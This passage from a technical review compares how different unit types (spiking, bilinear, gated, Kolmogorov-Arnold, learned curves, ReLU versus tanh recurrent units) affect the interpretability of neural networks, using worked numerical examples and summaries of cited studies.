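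Neftci and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a surrogate gradient. The network still sends all-or-nothing spikes, but the gradient calculation replaces the step with a smooth S-shaped curve. One common choice gives

k σ(k(U − 1)) × [1 − σ(k(U − 1))], with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where k sets how steep the curve is. For a unit with a voltage of 0.5, this gives 0.07 if k is 10 and 0.35 if k is 5, while the true effect of a tiny change is zero. Training works well with many different curves, but an explanation could change noticeably depending on which one the analyst picks.

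Gygax and Zenke (2024), in *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks*, found that if a single unit fires at random, with a probability that follows the S-shaped curve, the surrogate gradient is exactly the gradient of the unit's average output. In networks with several layers, however, surrogate gradients are generally not the gradients of any substitute error function, so an explanation based on them does not describe a slightly smoothed version of the network either.

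### Explanation maps for spiking networks

One response was to avoid gradients altogether. Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals*, introduced the spike activation map, which highlights parts of an image where units fire in quick succession. Each unit gets a score based on its earlier spikes:

N = Σ exp(−γ(t − t′)), summed over earlier spikes at times t′

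With γ = 0.5, a unit that fired one and two steps ago scores 0.97, while one that fired five and six steps ago scores 0.13. At each position, the map adds up the scores of the units that are firing now. The idea comes from neuroscience, where closely spaced spikes are more likely to make the next neuron fire.

The maps looked sensible. For a picture of a lion, an early layer's map highlighted features such as the eyes and nose, and a later layer's map highlighted the whole face. But Kim and Panda judged the maps' accuracy by how closely they resembled maps that Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, produced for an ordinary network, and that network may not solve the task in the same way. The maps also don't depend on which class the network chose, so they can't show why it answered "lion" rather than "tiger".

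Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023), in *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks*, used a stricter test. They removed the input spikes that a map ranked as most important and measured how quickly accuracy fell. The results for spike activation maps differed between datasets, so high activity is an unreliable sign of influence. On CIFAR-10, the maps did worse than a random ranking, and reversing their rankings improved the results. On hand gestures recorded with an event camera, which produces spikes only when something moves, the original maps did better than the reversed ones.

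Bitar and colleagues' own methods use surrogate gradients. When the best of these methods was applied to the gesture recordings, removing fewer than 5% of the possible spikes was enough to eliminate the network's support for its original answer. Surrogate gradients can evidently find important inputs even though they are not true gradients.

Spiking units make it harder to measure accurately how much each input contributes. In an ordinary network, a method called integrated gradients gives every pixel a score, and the scores add up to the difference between the network's output for the image and its output for a blank one. *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot, 2026) found that in small spiking transformers the total was typically off by about a quarter.

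Their alternative, thermal integration, starts by making the units fire at random at roughly their usual rates, so that their activity carries no information about the image beyond those rates. It then gradually restores normal operation, one patch of the image at a time, and credits each change in the output to the patch just adjusted, so the scores add up exactly to the total change. In six tests that removed or inserted patches, thermal integration had nearly the best average rank of ten methods and never ranked below fourth. But with the settings Sotero and colleagues used, explaining one image takes about 13,000 runs of the network.

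Scores that add up can still be wrong. Sotero and colleagues also tried a variant that randomised only the attention links and started with half of them switched on. Its scores added up just as exactly, but they did slightly worse than random scores on all six tests.

### Spiking networks as logical formulas

All-or-nothing signals allow one kind of exact explanation. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) rewrites small spiking networks as logical formulas, with a true-or-false variable for every unit at every time step.

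Suppose a unit has a threshold of 2, a voltage of 0, and three inputs a, b and c, each with a weight of 1. It fires exactly when at least two inputs are on. If all three are on, "a and b are on" is enough to explain the spike, because a and b together guarantee it whether or not c is on, and neither alone would. "a and c are on" explains the spike equally well, so the explanation is not unique.

Kar and colleagues proved that their formulas match the spiking network exactly, whereas rules extracted from dendritic logic units can differ from the trained unit's behavior near its thresholds. To make an exact match possible, they used units without a leak and allowed only the weights 0 and 1, or −1, 0 and 1.

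They trained networks on handwritten digits and used an automatic solver to find explanations, which are sets of pixels that guarantee the network's output. For networks with 8 to 32 hidden units that distinguished three digits, the faster of two methods took three to eight minutes per explanation, and the explanations contained 98 to 214 of the 784 pixels on average. For networks with 32 to 128 hidden units and all ten digits, the search took between 16 minutes and an hour, and the explanations contained 280 to 437 pixels. A person would learn little from an explanation that lists more than half the image, even though it is correct.

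The exact formulas are more useful for checking other methods. Kar and colleagues compared them with SHAP, a popular method that estimates the importance of inputs by sampling. On average, 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant had no connection to the hidden layer, so they could not have affected the answer.

### Neurons that fire together in a spiking ResNet-18

Solving logical formulas is impractical for networks with millions of weights. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (June 2026), by Maria Papadopouli's group in Crete and colleagues at Harvard Medical School, instead uses a method from neuroscience to look for groups of neurons that fire together. The network studied is a spiking ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. It has 11.2 million parameters, processes each image for four time steps and classifies 72.18% of test images correctly.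 Its neurons fire about 0.072 times per image, or once every 14 images.

The researchers ran 10,000 test images through the network, which gave each neuron a record of 40,000 ones and zeros. They then calculated the correlation between each neuron's spikes and those of neurons in the previous layer. To estimate the correlation expected by chance, they shifted the records in time and repeated the calculation 150 times. A neuron's input ensemble consists of the neurons in the previous layer whose correlation with it is more than four standard deviations above the average for the shifted records.

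Even weak correlations can pass this test. Suppose two neurons each fire 800 times in 40,000 steps, and fire together 80 times. Chance would produce about 16 coincidences, so the correlation is highly significant, even though each neuron fires without the other nine times out of ten. Near the end of the network, about 14% of pairs passed, which implies ensembles of roughly a thousand neurons.

The researchers compared how many members of an ensemble fired at each step with how often the target neuron fired. The relationship often looked like a ReLU. The target rarely fired when few members did, but above a threshold its probability of firing rose in nearly a straight line. On average, the threshold was about 16% of the ensemble firing together, and only about 8% of co-firing events exceeded it. Knowing which members had fired added little to predictions of the target's firing, so an analyst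 could replace about a thousand separate signals with one count.

Neurons were also most informative about the image when co-firing was high. In the last layer, the more of a neuron's ensemble fired, the more likely the image was to belong to the neuron's preferred class or one with a similar meaning. Averaging activity over all time steps could easily miss these rare events of high co-firing, just as simplified models of nerve cells missed spikelets.

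The ReLU-like relationship calls for caution. The researchers chose ensemble members because they fire with the target, so the target's firing rate was likely to rise with their number, though the flat part of the curve was less predictable. They also analysed only neurons that a ReLU fitted well. In a check of whether the slopes were stable, this rule excluded 11 neurons in the late pair of layers but 5,946 in the middle pair, most of the neurons sampled there.

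Replacing 90% of each image's signal with random noise disrupted the pattern. Neurons fired less, and the remaining high co-firing events mostly occurred for images unrelated to the neuron's preferred class. Adversarial changes, which were too small to notice, had milder effects. The response curves kept their general shape, and the curves of the neurons with the most information about the class changed least.

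The researchers also shuffled the trained weights within each layer. In the early and middle layers, the share of significant correlations hardly changed, so such correlations alone are not evidence that a network has learned anything. The ReLU-like responses disappeared, and deeper layers no longer formed coherent ensembles. But shuffling also left fewer than 40% of neurons active in one pair of layers and fewer than 10% in another, and this low activity alone might explain both changes.

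All of these results are correlational. Many ensemble members have no direct connection to their target, and both may simply respond to the same feature of the image. The researchers say they still need to add causal tests. One such test would be to silence a neuron's ensemble and see whether the neuron stops firing, then do the same with equally active neurons outside the ensemble. The researchers also did not analyse an ordinary ResNet-18 in the same way, so the study does not show whether spikes make the network easier to understand.

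### Population factors and geometric roles

If individual spikes are hard to interpret, an analyst can look at factors, which are weighted sums of many neurons' activity. Suppose each of 100 neurons fires independently with probability 0.2 at every step. A single neuron's output jumps between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.4, but the average of all 100 stays close to 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Connections between neurons can make factors even steadier. *Comparison of FORCE trained spiking and rate neural networks* notes that with fast, strong connections, neurons can compensate for one another, so spike times vary between repetitions while the population's overall activity stays stable.

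In 2023, Brian DePasquale and colleagues extracted factors from rate networks, whose units send continuous values, and trained spiking networks to produce the same factors. The two kinds of network then have the same low-dimensional description, even though their units' outputs look very different. An analyst could look for fixed points in the rate network and use them to explain the spiking one. But a spiking network that learned the task without being trained to match these factors might use different ones.

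In networks designed for spike coding, single neurons also have exact roles. Sophie Denève, Christian Machens and colleagues developed these networks from the principle that a neuron should fire only when its spike reduces the error in the network's output. If x is the target, y is the current output, and a spike from neuron i moves the output by Dᵢ, the rule is:

fire if Dᵢ · (x − y) > |Dᵢ|²/2

The left side is the neuron's voltage and the right side is its threshold. Suppose the output is a point on a plane, and four neurons each move it 0.2 in a different direction (right, left, up or down). The "right" neuron fires when the output is more than 0.1 too far left. If the output is 0.12 too far left, one spike leaves it 0.08 too far right. The four thresholds form a square around the target, and each neuron keeps the output from crossing one side.

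In this picture, removing the "right" neuron opens one side of the square, and nothing corrects an output that drifts to the left. With eight neurons pointing in evenly spaced directions, the missing neuron's two neighbours partly close the gap, and the error in that direction can grow only from 0.1 to about 0.14. An analyst who removes a neuron may therefore see little effect even when that neuron has a definite role.

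*Constructing precisely computing networks with biophysical spiking neurons* (2014) extends spike coding to more realistic neurons and synapses. *Approximating nonlinear functions with latent boundaries in low-rank excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* (2023) develops the geometric approach for networks that compute nonlinear functions and have separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons.

The geometric account requires specific connections between neurons. In the basic version, a spike from neuron j must change the voltage of neuron i by −Dᵢ · Dⱼ. In a network with 100 neurons and two outputs, all 10,000 weights therefore follow from 200 numbers, and the weight matrix has rank at most 2. Designers can build this structure in, but ordinary training with surrogate gradients does not impose it, so there is no reason to expect neurons in the spiking ResNet-18 to have such exact roles.

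## Units that multiply inputs or learn their own response curve

Memory and spikes make a unit harder to analyse with algebra, but multiplication can make it easier. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums for each unit and multiplies them, with no other response curve:

h = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

W and V hold the two sets of weights. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to work out from the weights alone what a bilinear layer computes.

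### Splitting a layer into eigenvectors

Take a layer with two inputs and two units, whose output y is the first unit minus the second:

h₁ = x₁ × (2x₁ + 4x₂)

h₂ = x₂ × x₂

y = h₁ − h₂ = 2x₁² + 4x₁x₂ − x₂²

Every output of a bilinear layer is a quadratic form like this one, a weighted sum of products of two inputs. The weights fit into a symmetric table Q. Here its rows are (2, 2) and (2, −1), because the two off-diagonal entries share the weight of 4 on x₁x₂. Any symmetric table splits into eigenvectors, which are directions at right angles to one another, each with an eigenvalue that gives its strength. This table has the eigenvector (2, 1) with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −2) with eigenvalue −2. In terms of these directions, the output is

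y = 3(2x₁ + x₂)²/5 − 2(x₁ − 2x₂)²/5

where 5 is the squared length of each eigenvector.

| Input | From (2, 1) | From (1, −2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| (1, 1) | 5.4 | −0.4 | 5 |

The direction (2, 1) counts as evidence for the output and (1, −2) as evidence against it. Neither unit has either role alone, so an analyst can describe the layer without being able to label its units. This single description is exact for every input, whereas a ReLU layer follows a different rule for each pattern of active units. An analyst can also drop the weaker eigenvectors to get a shorter, approximate description. Keeping only (2, 1) gives 5.4 instead of 5 for the input (1, 1).

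Squaring removes the sign, so the inputs (2, 1) and (−2, −1) produce the same output. With an added constant input of 1, their outputs can differ.

### Digits, clothes and negation

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with one bilinear layer to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Each class has its own table Q. In the digit network they examined, each table had 512 eigenvectors, but only a small fraction had non-negligible eigenvalues. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The strongest eigenvectors for the digit 5 detect its horizontal top stroke and its lower curve, and those for trousers detect the gap between the legs. The top eigenvectors were similar across repeated training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

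The weights also showed that, in a network trained without added noise, some eigenvectors relied on pixels near the edge of the image that were almost always blank. Pearce and colleagues exploited this flaw by building a mask over those pixels that made the network misclassify digits, which confirmed that the eigenvectors affect its decisions. But the cleanest eigenvectors came from networks trained on noisy images, so their readability is partly due to the training method.

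Another test used a puzzle in which a network labels an image "true" if it resembles one particular picture of a 1, or that picture's negative. Earlier solvers needed the training data and a hint. A bilinear network trained on the same labels had one large eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector was essentially the target picture. However, the method could not explain the puzzle's original network, which was not bilinear.

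Language models are harder to explain because their middle layers have no ready-made classes, so Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features as the outputs to explain. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one feature raises the probability of words such as "good" after "not". The feature's table shows that a negation word and a negative sentiment must occur together to activate it, much like an AND gate. The two strongest eigenvectors predicted the feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66.

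In three language models, the largest with 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors predicted most features with a correlation above 0.75 when those features were active. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for only about 56% of the variance. The result also depended heavily on the autoencoder. In one layer, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. So reading the layer from its weights still requires well-chosen features, which researchers get from data.

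Bilinear layers perform almost as well as gated layers. The table shows the loss (lower is better) of small language models with a bilinear layer and with two gated designs, ReGLU and SwiGLU, which apply a nonlinear function to one of the two sums before multiplying them.

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

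### Stacking bilinear layers

Stacking bilinear layers complicates the algebra, because one layer multiplies inputs in pairs, two multiply up to four at a time, and three multiply up to eight. According to *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), a forerunner of Pearce and colleagues' study, the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. At a width of 512, this implies about 262,000 eigenvectors for two layers and 134 million for three.

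Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, avoided listing them all by simplifying the signals between layers while taking the whole network into account. They could remove about 70% of the internal dimensions of their three-layer network, which read house numbers from photographs, without losing accuracy. It was 85.4% accurate, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network of the same depth.

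They could also trace patterns resembling digits back to the image. This worked partly because the first two layers hardly multiplied features together. About 90% of the interaction strength in those layers involved the constant input, and multiplying a feature by a constant is ordinary weighting. A network whose task required multiplying features together in every layer could be much harder to interpret.

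Exact algebra also lets researchers compare networks without test data. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) developed a similarity score calculated from the weights of two bilinear networks. It equals 1 only if the networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor. Ordinary comparisons of weights lack this guarantee, because shuffling a network's units rearranges its weights without changing its behaviour.

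To test the score, they trained a house-number network to answer "9" whenever an image contained a small black diamond. It did so 96% of the time, and its accuracy on normal images was 81%. They then measured how clearly different scores separated versions of the network from before and after this training. Comparing outputs on normal images gave a separation of only 0.09. The weight-based score gave 0.24 overall and 0.43 for the output "9", which pointed to the affected class. The weight-based method requires an earlier version of the network for comparison, and it is better at locating the changed output than at locating the parts responsible for the change.

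The score also worked on a two-layer language model with a multiplicative form of attention, but most leading models use response curves that rule out the exact calculation. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) instead puts the multiplication in the autoencoder, which researchers can then apply to the activity of ordinary language models.

Larger bilinear models seem practical to train. In *Tensor Transformer Variants Are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026), replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference to models of about 500 million parameters. Models that also replaced standard attention needed about 4% more training data to reach the same loss. Smaller models with these changes did much worse, perhaps because Riggs used settings tuned for standard models. Nobody has yet shown that a bilinear model of this size is easy to reverse-engineer.

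### Do bilinear networks find cleaner solutions?

A small informal experiment compared bilinear, SwiGLU and ReLU networks on tasks with a known structure. Each network had one layer of 64 hidden units, represented every number as a list of 32 values, and reached at least 99% accuracy. In one task, the networks added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 97. The experimenter broke each network's table of answers into waves and used entropy to measure how evenly the waves contributed. The ideal table uses 97 waves equally and scores 4.57. The bilinear network scored 4.33, SwiGLU 2.87 and ReLU 0.37.

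The experimenter concluded that the bilinear network had the cleanest solution, but the ReLU network used only five to seven main waves, which could be easier to describe. The comparison also favoured the bilinear network by giving each of its two weighted sums one number, while the other networks received both numbers together. In a similar task with multiplication, the bilinear table needed about 25 independent directions to capture 90% of its strength, and the ReLU table needed more than 90. However, the use of lists of 32 values limited the bilinear table to 32 directions. These results reflect the test's design more than which type of unit is easier to understand.

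### Gated units in large language models

Many large language models already multiply. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 as models that use SwiGLU. A SwiGLU unit computes two weighted sums, a gate g and a value u, and outputs

Swish(g) × u, where Swish(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

For a value of u = 2, it compares with a bilinear unit as follows:

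| Gate g | Swish(g) | SwiGLU output | Bilinear output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.97 | 9.93 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 2 |
| −1 | −0.27 | −0.54 | −2 |
| −5 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −10 |

The unit's output is almost exactly the product of its two inputs when the gate is strongly positive, and nearly zero when the gate is strongly negative. Trained models depend on this multiplication. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing the response to large positive g
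values made them perform worse.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) examines the weights of gated units in 12 language models. The gate and value weights of most units point in nearly perpendicular directions, so a unit usually checks two things. These can be two signs of the same concept, which the paper calls double checking. For example, if the gate reads the direction (1, 0) and the value reads (0, 1), both respond to a concept at (1, 1). The gated unit is a more precise detector than a unit that reads only one direction, because it responds positively in only a quarter of the plane instead of half.

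They also compared what each unit reads with what it adds to the residual stream. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, about a quarter of units wrote in a direction similar to one they read, and in some early-middle layers half did. Most of these units strengthened one signal only when another was present. For example, one unit in another model promotes "well" when both of its weighted sums indicate that "well" is likely, as after "Oh". In the last layers, more units weakened a signal they had detected.

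Multiplication also makes units harder to interpret, because a gated unit can respond strongly in either direction. With a gate of 5, a value of 2 gives about 10 and a value of −2 gives about −10. The unit adds its output pattern in the first case and subtracts it in the second, and the two cases may have unrelated meanings. Even a gate slightly below zero can matter, since it can make one unit that usually suppresses "again" promote it instead. Gerstner and Schütze chose their examples from units they expected to be readable, so a typical unit may be harder to explain.

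*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats each gated unit as two features, one for positive outputs and one for negative. When the gate g is strongly positive, the output is close to the product of g and the value u. This product equals (u + g)²/4 − (u − g)²/4, a split much like that of a bilinear layer into eigenvectors. The output is most positive for inputs along the sum of the gate and value weights, and most negative for inputs along the gate weights minus the value weights. Each feature therefore has a single input direction, as a simple unit does.

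At their strongest activations, these features were about as likely as transcoder features to have a single meaning, but they were less likely to across a broader range of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features were close copies of individual units. In late layers, these copies often made up about half of all feature activity. They were also the most reproducible features. Two training runs of a transcoder with a million features had only about 22,000 features in common, and nearly half of those were copies.

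Transcoders still captured some things that single units did not. For common two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while single units almost never did. In one example, three units that each had several meanings helped represent "red", and the transcoder combined them into cleaner features. It is unclear how much the model itself uses these combinations.

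The circuits that Arora and colleagues traced without transcoders also consist of gated units. About 200 units in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form in sentences such as "The parents are". Tracing a circuit through a multiplication requires a rule for dividing credit between the factors. If the factors are g = 2 and u = 3, removing either one eliminates the entire product of 6, so giving each full credit would count the product twice. Arora and colleagues give each factor half the credit, which adds up to the correct total, but a different division could produce a different circuit.

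### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

A gated unit multiplies according to a fixed rule. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, instead learns a separate curve for every connection, and its units simply add up the results:

yⱼ = φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + … + φⱼₙ(xₙ)

Each φ is usually a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces, and training can adjust its shape. Dendritic units that learn curves made of straight segments are similar, but each unit uses one curve for all its outgoing connections.

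Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced KANs in 2024 as a more accurate and interpretable alternative to ordinary networks. After training with a penalty that encourages few active connections, an analyst removes the weak ones and compares each remaining curve with familiar functions, such as a square or a sine. If every curve has a good match, the network becomes a formula. For instance, a KAN can multiply x and y with two hidden units:

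s = x + y

q = x² + y²

output = s²/2 − q/2 = xy

The analyst would find two straight lines and two parabolas in the first layer, and a parabola and a straight line in the second. These six curves are easy to check by eye, although a bilinear unit computes the same result with one multiplication.

Liu and colleagues reported that small KANs could match or beat much larger ordinary networks at fitting formulas and solving differential equations. They also used KANs to recover known relationships in knot theory and physics. KANs typically trained about ten times slower than ordinary networks with the same number of parameters.

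Later in 2024, Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang compared KANs with ordinary networks at equal numbers of parameters or operations. Ordinary networks generally did better on images, text, audio and standard machine-learning tasks, while KANs did better at representing formulas. When Yu and colleagues gave ordinary networks spline curves, the networks matched or beat KANs at formulas too. KANs' advantage at formulas therefore seems to come mainly from having flexible curves, not from putting a separate one on every connection.

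Wide KANs are also much less readable. A layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs has 10,000 curves, or 80,000 adjustable numbers if each curve has eight. An analyst could plot any one curve but could not keep track of them all. Many curves may have no familiar formula, and over a short range a parabola may fit a curve almost as well as a sine wave does. Small errors in matching curves to formulas can add up across layers.

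Liu and colleagues replied by focusing on science, where a short formula may exist and finding it can justify slower training. Their second version of KANs added units that multiply their inputs, and tools for finding separable parts and building known formulas into a network. This defence is reasonable for small scientific problems, but a KAN with thousands of irregular curves is still not readable.

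### One learned curve for a whole network

Sharing one learned curve across all units takes fewer parameters than learning a separate curve for each. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used curves made of straight segments, with about 50 adjustable points. They repeatedly trained networks from new starting weights and adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on images held out from each round. They then fixed the curve to compare new networks using it with networks using ReLU.

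On four standard image-classification datasets, the learned curves gave little or no improvement. When Teney and colleagues started from a ReLU, the learned curve looked almost exactly like GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. When they started from a flat line at zero, training produced wavelets, curves that ripple up and down, and networks using them were just as accurate. A designer who wants readable units can therefore choose the familiar GELU-like curve with little loss of accuracy on these tasks.

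Irregular learned curves were more useful on other tasks. They clearly improved accuracy when the same networks had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes. On 16 datasets of tabular data, learned curves closed the gap between ordinary networks and decision trees, and giving each column of the table its own curve worked best. An analyst could plot such a curve to see how the network first processes a variable, such as the day of the week, although later layers might combine the variables in complicated ways.

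*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to small transformers. Learned curves helped a great deal with simple algorithms. They made training on addition two to three times faster and kept narrower networks accurate on some tasks. Curves learned for one algorithm rarely helped with others. The gains on English text and code were small but carried over between datasets. Here, too, the best curves were mostly wavelets, and GELU was usually not the best even among curves of similar shape.

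When units share a curve, an analyst has to learn its shape only once, but a wavelet is harder to work with than a ReLU. A ReLU's output never falls as its weighted sum grows, whereas a wavelet's can rise, fall and change sign, so the inputs that activate a unit most strongly do not show how it responds to an even stronger signal. Exact analysis also takes more computation, because each unit has about 50 straight segments instead of two.

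## Whether the type of unit changes the solution a network finds

If every type of unit led to the same solution, a designer could pick the one that is easiest to analyse. An analyst could then study a piecewise-linear network, whose fixed points can be calculated exactly, to understand a network of smooth units trained on the same task. Two large comparisons of recurrent networks seem to disagree about whether the solution depends on the type of unit.

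### Thousands of networks with similar fixed points

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered every combination of four architectures, two response curves (ReLU and tanh), three widths, four strengths of weight penalty and 30 random starting points. One architecture was a basic ("vanilla") network of simple units. The other three, including the GRU and the LSTM, have richer units with learned gates.

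In the memory task, a network receives occasional pulses of 1 or −1 on three channels and must keep reporting the latest pulse on each. Networks typically store each of the eight possible combinations as a stable fixed point. These points are arranged roughly like the corners of a cube, and unstable fixed points between them route activity from one corner to another.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues first compared the geometry of the networks' activity by measuring how closely a linear transformation could align one network's responses with another's. Geometry differed systematically between architectures and between activation functions, but it was a poor indicator of what a network could do. On one task, trained and untrained ReLU networks resembled each other more than either resembled tanh networks.

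They then compared the fixed points without using their positions. They started each network 100 times from states close to each fixed point and recorded where it ended up. From this they built a graph with fixed points as nodes and arrows labeled with the probabilities of moving between them. On the memory task, the graphs were very similar for all architectures and both curves. On a task that required sine waves of different frequencies, each network had one fixed point per frequency, and the graphs again showed no systematic differences.

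In the third task, networks had to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other, with a context signal indicating which to add. All the architectures stored the running total along an approximate line of fixed points. The arrangement of points along this line hardly depended on whether a network had gates, but it did differ between ReLU and tanh, so the activation function seems to have mattered more here than the richness of the unit. Gates did affect how the total was represented, since gated networks spread it over many directions of activity while vanilla networks held it in one.

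The method can compare only networks with equal numbers of fixed points, which Maheswaranathan and colleagues call its main limitation. On the memory task, they discarded the fewer than 10% of networks that didn't have the most common number of fixed points. This probably makes the networks look a little more alike than they are, because a network with extra or missing fixed points may well solve the task differently.

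### Finding a small circuit inside a large network

In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) suspected that differences in geometry could reflect different mechanisms. They trained 100 networks of 100 units for each of six architectures. Each architecture used a ReLU, tanh or sigmoid curve (a sigmoid is S-shaped like tanh but runs from 0 to 1), with or without a rule that every unit must be either excitatory or inhibitory, as most neurons in the brain are. They analysed the best 50 networks of each type, and the other 50 gave similar results.

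In their main task, a network receives evidence for "left" or "right" from two sources at once, motion and colour. A context signal indicates which source counts, and the network must choose a side based on that source alone.

To find out how the networks did this, Tolmachev and Engel used latent-circuit fitting, a method from Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*. It searches for a circuit of only eight nodes that could generate the activity of the whole network:

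y = Qx

dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)

z = w_out x

Here y is the activity of the network's units, x the activity of the eight nodes, u the input and z the output. Each column of Q is the pattern in which one node's activity is spread over the units. If that pattern is (0.6, 0.8) across two units, for example, an activity of 5 in the node appears as 3 in one unit and 4 in the other. The fitting procedure adjusts Q and the three tables of weights until the circuit reproduces both the network's activity and the task's outputs. Two nodes represent context, four the sensory evidence and two the choices, so an analyst can read the connections between them directly.

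A good fit does not prove that the network works like the circuit, since a different circuit might generate similar activity. Langdon and Engel therefore tested their circuits by changing the large network's weights. A change to the circuit's connection from node j to node i corresponds to the change qᵢqⱼᵀ in those weights, where qᵢ and qⱼ are the two nodes' columns of Q. These changes shifted the large network's choices as the small circuit predicted.

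Tolmachev and Engel fitted circuits to the ten best networks of each type. The table shows how much of the variance the circuits explained.

| | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, separate excitatory and inhibitory units | 81% | 81% | 92% |
| Activity, no such rule | 71% | 75% | 89% |
| Behaviour, separate excitatory and inhibitory units | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Behaviour, no such rule | 95% | 95% | 97% |

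The circuits account for nearly all of the behaviour but leave 8% to 29% of the activity unexplained. Each circuit also uses the same curve as its network, which may favour mechanisms that suit that curve. Fitting a tanh circuit to a ReLU network, and the reverse, would show how much this matters.

### Inhibition and saturation

The fitted circuits ignore the irrelevant evidence in two different ways. When motion is relevant, a ReLU or sigmoid network works as follows:

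1. The motion-context node inhibits the colour nodes.
2. The colour input is too weak to overcome this inhibition, so the colour nodes stay nearly silent.
3. Only the motion nodes drive the choice.

A tanh network uses saturation, meaning that it pushes nodes onto the flat ends of the curve:

1. The context node drives the colour nodes close to 1 and the motion nodes close to −1.
2. These opposite values cancel at the output, so the network makes no choice before the evidence arrives.
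3. Motion input lifts the motion nodes onto the steep middle of the curve, which changes the output.
4. Colour input pushes the colour nodes further along the flat top, where their activity barely changes.

A simplified version with one relevant and one irrelevant node shows the difference. The input strength s stays between 0 and 1 during training. With ReLU, the relevant node computes max(0, s) and the irrelevant node computes max(0, s − 1). With tanh, the relevant node computes tanh(2s − 2) and the irrelevant node computes tanh(2s + 2).

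| Input s | ReLU, relevant | ReLU, irrelevant | Tanh, relevant | Tanh, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.76 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 (outside the training range) | 3 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Within the training range, both designs ignore the irrelevant input. An input of 3, which is outside that range, overcomes the inhibition in the ReLU design but has no effect on the saturated tanh node. Tolmachev and Engel found the same contrast in the full networks, where strong irrelevant evidence biased the choices of ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of tanh networks. This result is the best evidence that the mechanisms differ, because it does not depend on how well the small circuits fit.

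The tanh solution is more robust, but the researchers consider the other one closer to human behaviour. In the Stroop effect, for instance, people make more mistakes naming the colour of a word's ink if the word spells a different colour.

The two mechanisms also require different methods of analysis. In the ReLU example, an analyst can delete the irrelevant node without changing the output on normal inputs. The irrelevant tanh node also carries almost no information about its input, but setting it to zero removes the 0.96 that balances the other node. This shifts the output, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that the network was using colour to decide. Freezing the node at its average value for that context would avoid the mistake.

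The tanh networks probably found their solution because tanh units can have negative activity. Tolmachev and Engel did not allow negative output weights, so two active nodes could cancel at the output only if one of them had negative activity. The two flat ends of the tanh function cannot explain the solution alone, because a sigmoid also has two flat ends and the sigmoid networks relied on inhibition.

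In Tolmachev and Engel's two other tasks, networks had to report whether a number was above 0.5 or repeat a number after a delay. ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks again developed distinct patterns of activity and fixed points, and tanh networks differed most clearly. Tolmachev and Engel describe the sigmoid networks as closer to ReLU networks in one passage and as often equally far from both other types in another. They fitted circuits only for the context task, so it is less certain that the mechanisms differed on these two.

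Results from other tasks are also mixed. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) reports qualitatively similar results for ReLU and tanh networks that learned to track whether a running count was odd or even. But *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay* (2026) reports that networks tracking a position in space developed stronger fixed attractors and explored less when replaying past activity if they used saturating activation functions rather than ReLU.

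### When two mechanisms count as the same

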